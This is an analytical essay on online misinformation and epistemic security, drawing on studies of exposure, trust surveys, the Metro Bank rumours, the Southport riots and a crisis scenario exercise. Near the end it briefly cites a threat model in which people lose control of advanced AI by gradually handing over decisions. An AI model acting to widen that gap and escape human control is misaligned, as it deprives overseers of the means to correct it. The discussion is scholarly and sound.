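For years, observers believed that China's government paid people, the so-called 50-cent party, to argue with its critics online. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested this in a 2017 article in the *American Political Science Review*, using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails contained 43,757 posts that people had written to order in 2013 and 2014 and reported to the office. Nearly all of these people were government employees, who seem to have written the posts as part of their jobs.

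About four in five of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for the country, its martyrs or the Communist Party, and hardly any argued with anyone. They came in bursts, often when officials feared protests, for example after deadly riots in Xinjiang. King, Pan and Roberts concluded that the aim was to change the subject. This is flooding, and it makes sense for a government that can also delete posts, since arguing would draw attention to the complaint.

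They estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide. On commercial social media, the government fabricates about one post in 178, but the share is much higher at sensitive moments, when it concentrates its posts. They extrapolated the national figure from one district, so it could be well off. The researchers measured only what the government did, so whether the posts distracted readers is unknown.

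### What covert online campaigns lack

In all these cases the campaigner used a channel that already had an audience. People tuned in to RTLM for the music and to Fox for the news, and the tobacco companies placed their message in newspapers that readers bought anyway. An operator with new accounts has to build an audience first. The Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 supplied only a small part of what most users saw.

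Most of the campaigners also had powerful allies at home. RTLM broadcast on behalf of the people who controlled the army, and the tobacco industry had the support of Congress members, lawyers and farmers. Russian television in Ukraine was foreign, but it gained votes among people who had already backed pro-Russian politicians. Without such sympathisers, a foreign broadcast can backfire. Danning cites a study which found that Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio were more likely to vote for extreme Croatian nationalists.

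These campaigns did not all last long. The Nazis needed only weeks once they controlled the radio, and RTLM was on the air for about a year. Fox took longer to build its audience, and the tobacco companies needed decades because their goal was delay. Patience seems to matter most to campaigners who can't take over the channel.

Most covert online operations have no audience of their own and no domestic backing, and platforms often shut them down within months. Some operators partly get around this by placing articles in existing outlets, as the Iranian team with the invented journalists did. When a popular chatbot repeats a false claim, the claim also reaches people through a channel they already use.

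### How far old media can stand in for new

Rwandans in 1994 had two national radio stations, and newspapers had few readers in the countryside, where most people lived. Few audiences today depend so heavily on one medium. Even in Russia, where the state controls television, the share of people who named it among their main sources of news fell from 87 per cent in the mid-2010s to between 63 and 65 per cent in 2020–21, according to Re: Russia, an analysis project. Listeners with other sources can check a claim. They can also switch to a source that suits them better, which would strengthen the split that Peisakhin and Rozenas found.

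A broadcast also reaches all its listeners at once with the same words. An RTLM listener knew that the neighbours had probably heard the same call to violence, which matters to anyone deciding whether it is safe to join in. People reading a personalised feed can't assume that their neighbours have seen the same message.

The published cases may overstate broadcasting's usual effects, because scholars are drawn to famous propaganda. Danning also lists a study that found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany in 1989. The broadcast studies are probably the best available guide to what might happen if a government or owner took control of a dominant platform or chatbot and used it openly and persistently. The Twitter study of 2016 is a closer match for a few hundred fake accounts on a platform that someone else runs.

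## Exposure data, surveys and the dispute over the scale of harm

In 2016 a small group of Twitter users accounted for most exposures to Russian propaganda on the platform, and many of them probably already supported Trump. Researchers broadly agree that other false content also spreads unevenly, but they disagree about how much harm it does. *Nature* published articles on both sides of the argument on the same day in June 2024.

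### Low averages and heavy users

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on how often people see false and extremist content on social media. It concluded that most people seldom see such content, and that those who see a lot of it have usually gone looking for it. The table shows some of the American figures the paper relied on.

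| Content | How common it was | Who saw most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news websites, around the 2016 election | 5.9% of visits to news sites | The fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62% of the visits |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, 2016 | 6.7% of political links | 1% of users had 80% of the exposures |
| Extremist YouTube channels, 2020 | Fewer than 10% of viewers saw any | 6.3% of users had 80% of the exposures |

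From 2017 to 2021, untrustworthy websites received 0.1 to 4.4 per cent of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Fake news sites made up about 0.1 per cent of Americans' total media consumption, including television.

With exposure this uneven, almost nobody is near the average. If 10,000 people see an average of five dubious links a month, and 1 per cent of them account for 80 per cent of the exposures, those 100 people see 400 links each, or about 13 a day, while the other 9,900 average about one a month.

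Budak and colleagues think the press often reports large numbers without saying what they are a share of. Facebook's estimate that Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans was widely covered, but far fewer people heard that the trolls' posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Counts of shares and comments also mislead, because what people share in public differs from what they read in private. On Facebook, fake news sites received 7 per cent of clicks on links shared publicly at least 100 times, but only 2.5 per cent of clicks in representative data.

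They also argue that recommendation algorithms get too much of the blame. In an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, researchers switched some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the algorithm, and after three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed. On YouTube, only 0.4 per cent of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers reached those videos through subscriptions or links from other sites.

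Most of these studies count visits to websites on a list of untrustworthy publishers, so they overstate exposure when those sites publish something true and miss false stories that appear on other sites. Researchers also see little of what people read in phone apps. Nearly all the data come from the United States and Western Europe, and Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours working against false or misleading content, only 13 per cent of them on content from outside the United States.

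One of the researchers, David Rothschild, works for Microsoft. He told Undark (*Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*) that the company does not review its researchers' publications and that his four co-authors are academics.

### Newer data from Europe

More recent measurements look much worse at first sight. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) draws on about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Researchers sampled 500 posts per platform and country, giving widely viewed posts a proportionally higher chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers classified them. The last column also includes abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a misleading story without stating a falsehood.

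| Platform | False or misleading | Including borderline and abusive |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 43% |
| Facebook | 15% | 34% |
| YouTube | 12% | 27% |
| X | 11% | 32% |
| Instagram | 8% | 16% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 4% |

The percentages apply only to posts about five subjects at high risk of falsehood: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. If such posts make up a tenth of what a TikTok user sees, 2.5 per cent of the whole feed is false or misleading, which is within the range that Budak and colleagues report. The researchers collected the posts by searching for keywords, half of which were either common in misleading stories or ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects". Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) examined the project's first wave, from spring 2025, in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* and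 found that the choice of keywords can add more uncertainty than the sampling does. This makes TikTok's rise from about 20 per cent in that wave to 25 per cent less certain.

Many of the false or misleading posts probably come from people who believe them rather than from persuasion campaigns. Health accounted for 43 per cent of these posts, and the most common claim was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases.

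Two results are more directly relevant to campaigns. About a quarter of the false or misleading posts on TikTok, and a fifth of those on YouTube, were AI-generated, and across all platforms only 16.5 per cent of such AI-generated posts carried a visible label. Accounts that repeatedly posted misleading content received more engagement per post, relative to follower count, than credible sources did, by about 10 to 1 on X and 11 to 1 on YouTube. Science Feedback treats this as evidence about how platforms amplify content, but it may partly reflect what audiences like. Small accounts also tend to get more engagement per follower whatever they post, and the credible accounts were larger on average.

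### What counts as misinformation

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the argument that misinformation is too rare to matter. They say its prevalence is not negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions", and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviour.

Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, explain that a narrow definition based on a list of websites that fabricate stories excludes slanted or out-of-context reporting by ordinary news organisations. It also misses how false stories spread. A fringe site may start a rumour, a politician may repeat it, and a newspaper may then report the controversy, so people can pick up the gist without visiting the site.

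Research on COVID-19 vaccines shows how much the definition of misinformation matters. For a 2024 article in *Science*, Jennifer Allen and colleagues tested how much different headlines reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated, then combined the results with the number of views each link received on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced willingness more per view, but they received only 0.3 per cent of the views of vaccine-related links. Over 50 million people saw a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. The researchers wrote in *Scientific American* that misleading coverage of such rare deaths, much of it in reputable outlets, increased vaccine hesitancy nearly 50 times as much as the flagged content did.

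Brendan Nyhan, who wrote the *Nature* article with Budak, told the Pulitzer Center that it isn't useful to call the *Tribune* story misinformation. He has a point, because the death had happened and was news, and a definition that includes the story may include a great deal of normal journalism. But a definition that excludes it also excludes most of the measured harm. The story, which anti-vaccine campaigners could use unchanged, resembles the news feed that accurately reports only one group's crimes, except that the newspaper was not trying to mislead anyone.

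The two sides disagree less about politicians and established media than the titles of their papers suggest. Budak and colleagues say that journalists and political leaders often spread falsehoods to far larger audiences than those falsehoods reach directly online. They see this as a reason to worry less about what ordinary people see on social media, while Ecker's side sees it as a reason to count misinformation from every source. In a July 2023 survey, almost 40 per cent of Americans, and almost 70 per cent of Republicans, did not accept the result of the 2020 election as legitimate. The most prominent source of that belief was Donald Trump, who was president at the time of the election, and a measure based on lists of dubious websites would not count him as a source.

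### Harm to a few people

A small average effect can hide serious local harm. In a country with a million parents, only 10,000 might see many false claims about vaccines, and the claims might persuade 1,000 of them not to vaccinate their children. The national vaccination rate would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for an opinion poll to detect. But if those 1,000 parents all lived in one county with 20,000 parents, the county's rate would fall by five points. That could take it from 95 per cent, roughly the level needed to stop measles spreading, to 90.

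Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist who wrote the *American Psychologist* article with Ecker, makes a similar argument about elections. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), he says that when a few percentage points decide the result, a campaigner only needs to find a vulnerable subgroup.

Budak and colleagues don't deny this. They recommend that researchers and platforms focus on the people who see the most false and extremist content, since the risk of harm is greatest there. Rothschild described the two *Nature* articles as "talking past each other". The remaining disagreement is about how much the content affects its heaviest users. If 900 of the 1,000 parents in the example were already determined to refuse vaccines, the false claims caused only 100 refusals and lowered the county's vaccination rate by half a point.

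Institutions can also suffer harm that exposure studies don't measure, even when average opinion hardly changes. People who believed that the 2020 US election was stolen have run hate campaigns against poll workers and their families. A few hundred people can make the job unbearable, and an election office that loses experienced staff will run the next count less well.

### How much proof to demand

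Experiments show that false claims can change what people believe. According to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), the effects on beliefs are typically very large and the effects on attitudes considerably smaller. *Written Evidence*, which van der Linden submitted to a British parliamentary committee, cites several experiments in which misinformation lowered people's intention to be vaccinated. In one, by Loomba and colleagues (2021), the share of people who said they would definitely accept a COVID-19 vaccine fell by about six percentage points in both Britain and the United States. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites experiments on climate change in which people who saw misinformation were less likely to sign a petition against global warming.

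These experiments measure immediate reactions to claims the researchers chose, and mostly record what people say they will do. Evidence of effects on everyday behaviour is harder to interpret, as the best-known vaccine scare shows.

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* that falsely linked the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella to autism. Van der Linden regards the fall in vaccinations that followed in Britain as strong evidence that misinformation changes behaviour. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris who debated him for Undark, says that in the United States, refusals of this vaccine rose slightly while doctors took the paper seriously but the press had hardly mentioned it. He says vaccination rates there did not drop when heavy coverage came later. Undark's check confirmed the fall in Britain and found more claims of vaccine injury in the United States.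 Each man may therefore be right about the country he describes. The difference between the countries could reflect how far parents heard the claim from people they trusted.

Budak and colleagues want stronger evidence before anyone blames social media for broad social problems, and they recommend joint experiments by platforms and outside researchers. They also say that social media's aggregate effect on society is probably impossible to determine. If so, the decision whether to act depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Ecker and colleagues note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by insisting that the evidence was incomplete. Tay and colleagues add that ethical rules prevent researchers from exposing people to the most dangerous claims, and that platforms withhold much of the relevant data.

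Neither point shows that the harm is large. A demand for more proof can be a delaying tactic or a reasonable response to weak evidence. The proof required should depend on the remedy, because a government needs much better evidence to restrict speech than to publish accurate information about vaccines.

### Symptom or cause

Mercier argues more broadly that people seek out falsehoods that suit what they already want to believe. Injecting a healthy baby with something derived from a disease is counterintuitive, he says, so some parents will always distrust vaccines and look for reasons to refuse them. In this view, the Americans who stormed the Capitol in January 2021 already had strong beliefs about Trump and chose media that confirmed them.

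Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree with Ecker and colleagues that nobody should ignore misinformation. They accept that it shapes the form a false belief takes, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they think mistrust and polarisation explain both why people accept the claim and why they refuse the vaccine. The philosopher Daniel Williams makes a similar argument in *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease* and doubts that debunking or censorship will solve the underlying problem.

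Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that distrust makes people more receptive to falsehoods, which then deepen the distrust. In their earlier article, they compare this to a fire, which needs both a match and oxygen.

The made-up figures in the table show how both sides can be partly right. In this example, 90 per cent of the population trust doctors and 10 per cent don't.

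| | Refuse the vaccine without false claims | Refuse the vaccine with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust doctors | 2% | 3% |
| People who distrust doctors | 10% | 20% |
| Whole population | 2.8% | 4.7% |

Removing the false claims would cut the refusal rate, 4.7 per cent, by 1.9 percentage points. Making everyone trust doctors while the claims still circulated would cut it by 1.7 points. Doing both would cut it by 2.7 points rather than 3.6, because some people refuse only when they both distrust doctors and hear the false claims, and either remedy alone would prevent their refusals. There is therefore no single fraction of refusals due to distrust, but a government can still compare the remedies by cost and likelihood of success.

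Real data can't yet fill in such a table with confidence. Van der Linden (2025) reported that misinformation and distrust independently predict vaccine denial. That counts against the idea that distrust explains everything, but it doesn't establish that either one causes denial.

### Trust and concern in surveys

Surveys show widespread worry and low trust, but not a steady worldwide collapse in trust. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found in its *Digital News Report 2025* that 40 per cent of people across 48 countries and territories trust most news most of the time. This was the same as in the previous two years and four points below the pandemic peak. Trust was highest in Finland, at 67 per cent, and lowest in Greece and Hungary, at 22 per cent.

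In the same survey, 58 per cent of people were concerned about what is true and false in online news. The share was 73 per cent in the United States and in the African countries surveyed, but 46 per cent in Western Europe. Asked who poses the biggest threat of false or misleading information, 47 per cent named national politicians and the same share named online influencers.

The United States has seen a much steeper decline. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 28 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, the lowest share since Gallup first asked the question in the 1970s. Among Republicans the figure was 8 per cent. The Pew Research Center asked a different question the same autumn and found that 56 per cent of Americans had at least some trust in information from national news organisations. The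 level of trust clearly depends on the wording, so comparing answers to the same question over time is safer.

Even a consistent series can't show why trust fell. Gallup's figure dropped from 72 per cent in 1976 to 53 per cent in 1997, before most Americans used the internet. Since then, cable news has become more partisan, politicians have attacked the press, and news organisations have made serious mistakes. Covert campaigns may have contributed, but all these things happened over the same years, and no comparable group of Americans was unaffected by them.

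Comparing individuals doesn't show whether false stories reduce trust in the media, because people who already distrust the media may be more likely to look for other sources. Budak and colleagues cite surveys that followed the same people over time and found that hostility towards the other party predicted which media they used, but media use didn't predict hostility. Researchers would need something like the hills in the broadcast studies, which separated exposure from people's choice of what to watch. Surveys also rarely distinguish a justified loss of trust in poor outlets from doubt about reliable ones.

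### Comparing countries

An index of "epistemic vulnerability" ranks 20 Western democracies by adding up three national averages from surveys: how often people think they encounter disinformation, how much they distrust the news media, and how hard they find it to tell true from false. Hungary and Greece rank as the most vulnerable, the United States fourth, and Denmark as the second least vulnerable. The surveys date from 2018 to 2021.

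Countries with many political parties and large audiences for public television tended to score better, while those with strong populist parties, ideological polarisation or a partisan press tended to score worse. The model predicts that Britain would move from twelfth most vulnerable to sixth most vulnerable if its public television audience shrank to the American level.

With only 20 countries and six or seven explanatory factors, predictions like this are very uncertain. The researcher who built the index also acknowledges that the data can't establish causes. Public television may make citizens better informed, or countries where people already trust institutions may be more willing to pay for it.

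The index also measures perceptions, not how well newsrooms and courts work. A public that correctly distrusts a government-controlled press would score as more vulnerable than one that wrongly trusts it. Frequent warnings about disinformation could also raise a country's score by making people think they encounter more of it. The ranking is more useful for showing where people feel unsure what to believe than for measuring the effects of foreign or domestic campaigns.

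### The belief that other people are gullible

Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to a survey that Budak and colleagues cite. Fact-checkers found a much lower share, 25 per cent, even in TikTok content on high-risk subjects. The survey's respondents may be counting news they merely consider biased.

People also tend to think that misinformation affects others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) ran four surveys of about 300 people each, two in Britain and two in the United States. The strongest predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was how much more vulnerable they thought others were, especially strangers rather than friends and family. Those who worried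 more were also more willing to share alarming stories about misinformation. Mercier suggests that such stories appeal to people because it is comforting to attribute votes for the other side to watching the wrong channel rather than to wanting different things.

People on average can tell true news from false news. Pfander and Altay (2025), in *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, combined 67 articles reporting experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they were better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. However, most of these experiments used short items such as headlines, and Tay and colleagues warn that longer and more carefully built deceptions may be harder to spot.

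Some fears about misinformation are justified, because a small group consumes most of the false content. But overestimating other people's gullibility can also do harm. Nisbet and colleagues (2021), cited by Tay and colleagues, found that people who assumed election misinformation had influenced others were less satisfied with democracy. A voter who thinks lies fooled the other side's supporters has a reason to see its victory as illegitimate, even if hardly any of those supporters saw the lies.

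## Crises, scenario exercises and the long-term argument

Exposure data and surveys mostly describe ordinary times, when someone who believes a false story usually doesn't act on it. In an emergency, people have to act within hours, often based on what they expect others to do, and a few people acting on a false belief can do a lot of damage.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a quiet crowd may differ very little from one that riots. In his example, each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs no company, another needs one other rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds have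 almost identical attitudes, so an opinion poll would not reveal the difference between them.

Bank runs work in a similar way. SUERF's *Preventing unnecessary runs* explains that seeing others withdraw money encourages people to withdraw even if they don't need to. In the simulations of *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), the risk of failure jumped once the rate at which news spilled over between the customers of different banks reached about 0.10, rather than climbing steadily.

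A rumour can have a large effect in one place and none in another, and it doesn't need a campaign behind it. In 2017 an argument between two men on an Underground platform at Oxford Circus led to a stampede among Christmas shoppers after false reports of gunfire spread on Twitter. Seger points out in *Exploring epistemic security* that nobody intended the stampede.

### The Metro Bank rumours

In January 2019 Metro Bank, a British bank with 1.7 million customers, discovered an accounting error that left a gap in its funding. By May its shares had fallen 70 per cent, according to Which?'s *Metro Bank share price plummets* (2019), and it was trying to raise £350 million from investors. Then a WhatsApp message advised anyone with an account or safe deposit box there to empty it, because the bank was facing "a lot of financial difficulties". Euromoney's *WhatsApp pours fuel on Metro Bank’s PR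 fire* describes subsequent rumours that the bank would not open on Monday 13 May and that customers who had not cleared their boxes by then would lose the contents.

No evidence has emerged that anyone organised the rumour. A spokesperson for the bank said in London Loves Business' *Rumours circulated over Metro Bank’s financial health* (2019) that it began on a Saturday and was "very localised" in west London, which sounds more like friends and relatives forwarding a warning than a campaign. Other information was available, since the press had covered the bank's troubles for months and the bank denied the story that weekend. The original message was partly right, because the bank did have financial difficulties, but the claim that customers were about to lose their belongings was invented.

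Long queues formed at several branches, but the damage was small. The Financial Times' *Metro panic shows need for more proactive regulation* (2019) reported that a few dozen customers had emptied their safe deposit boxes, and called comparisons with Northern Rock, the British bank that collapsed in 2007, irresponsible. Northern Rock had depended on bond markets for most of its funding, whereas Metro Bank relied on deposits. Emptying a safe deposit box also does not withdraw money from the bank.

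The shares fell another 11 per cent on the Monday, as City AM's *Metro Bank shares sink to fresh all-time lows after Whatsapp rumours* reported, though investors were also waiting for the £350 million share issue. Metro Bank soon raised new capital, and Which? quotes the regulator as saying that the bank was profitable and had enough capital and cash. The rumour changed some people's behaviour, but too few acted to threaten the bank, and those who did mostly acted in a way that could not hurt it.

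### False claims before the Southport riots

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. At 5.51pm a website called Channel3Now posted a false name for him on X and said he had arrived by small boat the year before. The post received nearly two million views before it came down, according to *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder*, a review by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. By 3pm the next day, 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the false name more than 30,000 times. A mob then besieged Southport's mosque and tried to set it on fire, and riots spread to towns and cities across England and Northern Ireland. By January 2025 the police had made 1,804 arrests.

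Some politicians and newspapers suspected Russia. A former head of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, called the website's story an example of Vladimir Putin's "grey warfare". That week the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Did Russian disinformation fuel the Southport protests?* (2024) reported that very little was known for sure. The BBC's *The real story of the news website accused of fuelling riots* later traced people connected with Channel3Now to Pakistan, Canada and the United States, and found that the site was a commercial operation that collected crime news to earn money from social media. The suspicion rested on old Russian videos on Channel3Now's YouTube channel, which the site said it had bought second-hand from a Russian seller. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels repeated the false story but were not its source.

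A loose group of influencers with a record of posting conspiracy theories and anti-immigration material did most of the spreading. A LinkedIn post blaming a "migrant" reached only a few hundred people there, but within an hour somebody had put a screenshot of it on X, and copies had more than two million views within a few hours. X gives paying users more prominence and a share of advertising revenue, which the BBC put at about $10 to $20 per million views. At that rate, two million views would earn at most $40, so an account has to post constantly to make a living.

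The riots were also only loosely organised. The inspectorate found no "conclusive or compelling evidence" that any specific group had planned or coordinated them. Influencers urged people to gather, and the man who ran the Telegram channel Southport Wake Up was jailed for seven and a half years. But most of the rioters were locals without links to extremist groups. Of 52 people charged over disorder in Manchester and Bolton, only three came from elsewhere. The police arrested 147 children, many of whom told the Children's Commissioner that they had joined in on the spur of the moment, out of curiosity, for the thrill, or to get back at the police. People who joined in for these reasons need not have believed the false name, though those who started the trouble may have.

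Official silence only partly explains the Southport rumours, though many accounts blame it. That evening the police announced the arrest of a 17-year-old from a village in Lancashire, and at 8.05pm, two hours and 14 minutes after Channel3Now's post, they confirmed that he was born in Cardiff. They did not name him, because English law normally protects the identity of defendants under 18, and a judge lifted that protection only on 1 August. The force felt that its corrections had limited success. A faster statement might have left less room for speculation, but the riots began almost a day after the police had contradicted the main claim.

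In May 2025, a man drove into the crowd at Liverpool's football parade. Officials quickly disclosed his ethnicity, which helped to stop false stories from spreading, according to *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* (2025) by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Full Fact doubts that this will always work. The man was white and British, so the disclosure contradicted the rumours. If the police disclosed ethnicity only when it was likely to calm people, the public would soon take silence as confirmation of a rumour.

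Estimates differ on how much the false claims contributed. The inspectorate calls online posts a main cause of the disorder's severity and spread. Andrew Chadwick, who studies online misinformation at Loughborough University, told Full Fact (2024) that they were important but were one ingredient in "a very complicated mix". The police had recorded significant activity against hotels for asylum seekers that spring, yet rated the threat of violent disorder as low. The murder of three children by an immigrant's son might have led to riots even without the false name, but nobody can test this.

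In a similar episode in June 2026, false images of the victim of a stabbing in Belfast circulated alongside real footage before disorder in the city, according to Crest Advisory, a consultancy on crime and policing. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that researchers counted at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and early 2026 in which AI-made falsehoods or manipulated AI tools played a role. The count shows that such material now regularly appears after attacks, but it does not show that the material changed what happened next.

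### A banking panic on paper

In September 2025 Demos, a British think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government to work through four invented crises. The scenarios were a financial crash, a far-right chemical attack that deepfakes blame on a minority, AI corrupting the digital records that courts rely on, and a foreign technology power using its control of Britain's digital infrastructure as leverage. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger et al., 2026), published in January, reports the results.

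The crash unfolds as follows in the version that Seger has described:

1. Hostile states spend months weakening confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible reports, trolls and targeted falsehoods.
2. Customers discover small but genuine thefts from their accounts. The campaigners present these as proof of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances.
3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial experts.
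4. So many people try to move their money that banking apps slow down and fail.
5. One bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, and the public takes this as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

Several steps in the scenario have precedents. Criminals used a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance broadcaster, to persuade one person to put £76,000 into an investment fund that did not exist. British banks run on old computer systems that have failed before. The last step resembles the run on Northern Rock, which began when customers heard that the bank had gone to the Bank of England for emergency funding. That run stopped within days, once the government guaranteed the deposits. Perhaps the most useful question the scenario raises is whether a guarantee would work as well if the public had stopped believing the government.

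An exercise like this helps people find gaps before an emergency exposes them. Participants mapped who would depend on whom, played attackers, and then added possible remedies to see what each would change. They concluded that no single measure would be enough and identified seven areas for government action.

The exercise can't show how likely the crisis is. If the first of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of happening, and each later step had a 50 per cent chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would happen about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent a step, it would happen about a third of the time. Adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes that exact story less likely. There may be other routes to the same panic, which would raise the overall risk. The exercise also can't establish that bad information is a leading cause of crises, because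 the organisers asked participants to imagine crises in which it was.

Seger says that earlier exercises of this kind proved predictive, anticipating the communication failures of COVID-19 and something like the Southport riots. Distillations/Constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026) describes a 2018 scenario involving a global pandemic, with speculation about its origin and an added burden on health services. The participants deserve credit for that, but a pandemic was already near the top of the British government's list of risks, and a fair assessment would also count the scenarios that haven't happened.

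### Does the level a society needs keep rising?

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, makes a more ambitious argument. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war.) It does not depend on epistemic security being especially poor today or on the threats getting much worse. It can be set out in three steps:

- A society needs some minimum level of epistemic security, which Seger calls the threshold level, to prepare for and respond to the crises it faces.
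- That minimum is rising.
- Protecting epistemic security should therefore be a priority for anyone trying to prevent catastrophes, because a society below the minimum would handle all of them badly.

Vaccination illustrates the idea. Suppose 75 per cent of people will follow sound medical advice, and a vaccine blocks infection completely. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the disease dies out once about 67 per cent are immune, so 75 per cent is enough. If each would infect six others, the required share is about 83 per cent, so 75 per cent is too few, even though people are no more gullible than before.

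The example also shows a difficulty with the idea of one minimum level, since crises differ in what they require. Deflecting an asteroid takes a few thousand specialists and a government willing to pay them, and what everyone else believes hardly matters. A vaccination campaign needs most of the population to take part. Avoiding a bank run requires enough depositors to stay calm at a particular time.

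It is also unclear whether the demands are rising, though some probably are. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, far faster than they could have by queuing, leaving the authorities only hours to respond. But societies can also reduce how much their members need to know. Deposit insurance means that most savers don't have to judge whether their bank is sound, which is one reason a rumour is less dangerous to a bank today than it was in 1930. A country worried about falling below the minimum could therefore build more arrangements that work even when people are confused, and this may be easier than reducing the confusion.

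The present level is just as hard to determine, and there is no agreed measure of either the level or the minimum. Seger's view in 2022 was that good information had never been easier to obtain, but that people struggled to tell which information to trust. A rising minimum also does not by itself show danger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a widening gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them may still leave an adequate margin, while a steady gap may already be unsafe. Similarly, a minimum that rises from 40 to 50 on some scale does not endanger a society at 70.

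The argument for prioritising epistemic security is that it could help reduce many different risks. CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an account by organisers of the Stanford conference where Seger presented the paper, calls it a "fix all" strategy. Yang and Sandberg (2022) make a related case for improving how groups pool what they know in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*.

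Suppose ten dangers are each expected to kill 10,000 people. A programme that improves public information and so reduces all ten by 2 per cent saves 2,000 lives, while a programme that reduces one of them by 15 per cent saves 1,500. If the general programme's effect is only 1 per cent, it saves 1,000 lives and the specific programme is better. Researchers have no estimate that could distinguish a 2 per cent effect from a 1 per cent effect. A similar argument would also support spending more on schools or on competent civil servants. Seger's argument is a good reason to study the effects of improving public information, but it doesn't yet show that this should take priority.

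### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Beyond any single emergency, the longer-term worry is that a society may lose its ability to notice that it has gone wrong. Eliot Higgins, who founded the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin argued in a 2025 report for Demos that democracy works only when citizens can see and trust verification, deliberation and accountability. According to CAMD's *Demos reports on framework for tackling*, they expect democracies without these to hollow out and finally collapse.

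Slower correction matters because mistaken policies accumulate. Suppose a country adopts ten mistaken policies a year and each year repeals a fifth of those still in force. The number in force settles at 50, when the country repeals ten a year and adopts ten more. If disputes over basic facts halve the rate of repeal, the number settles at 100. Citizens then live with twice as many mistaken policies, even though the government makes no more mistakes than before. The tobacco companies' campaign also delayed the correction of an error without preventing it.

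A more extreme possibility is that correction stops altogether. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for one set of values becoming entrenched for an extremely long time, and a false belief could become entrenched with it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between disasters people can recover from and disasters that destroy the means of recovery. Writing about advanced AI, they warn that people could lose control gradually by handing over decisions. Damage to epistemic security would matter most if it broke the institutions that find errors, because people would then lack the means to recover.

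Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, dominated Soviet biology from the late 1930s until the mid-1960s. His ideas lasted because the state backed him and dismissed, imprisoned or silenced his critics, not because competing claims confused the public. Higgins and Martin's worry seems most realistic for societies that can't agree on anything. Permanent agreement on something false is a different problem, which disagreement helps prevent, and it is mainly a risk where someone has the power to suppress dissent.

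### The case against treating knowledge as a security matter

That history gives critics a reason to distrust the word "security". In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) draw on securitisation theory from international relations, which holds that whoever convinces others that something's existence is threatened also gains permission to use exceptional measures to protect it. They fear that a "global security elite" would decide what counts as a threat to humanity and pass off its own interests as everyone's.

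Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, so a policy of guarding against risks has no obvious limit. Guarding against risks from speech would be especially open-ended, since almost any claim could contribute to some future crisis. Hobson and Corry are criticizing a general proposal for protecting humanity from extinction, and they mention Seger's work only in passing, as an example of how many things scholars now want to secure. Hobson works at the Cambridge centre that ran the 2020 workshops on epistemic security.

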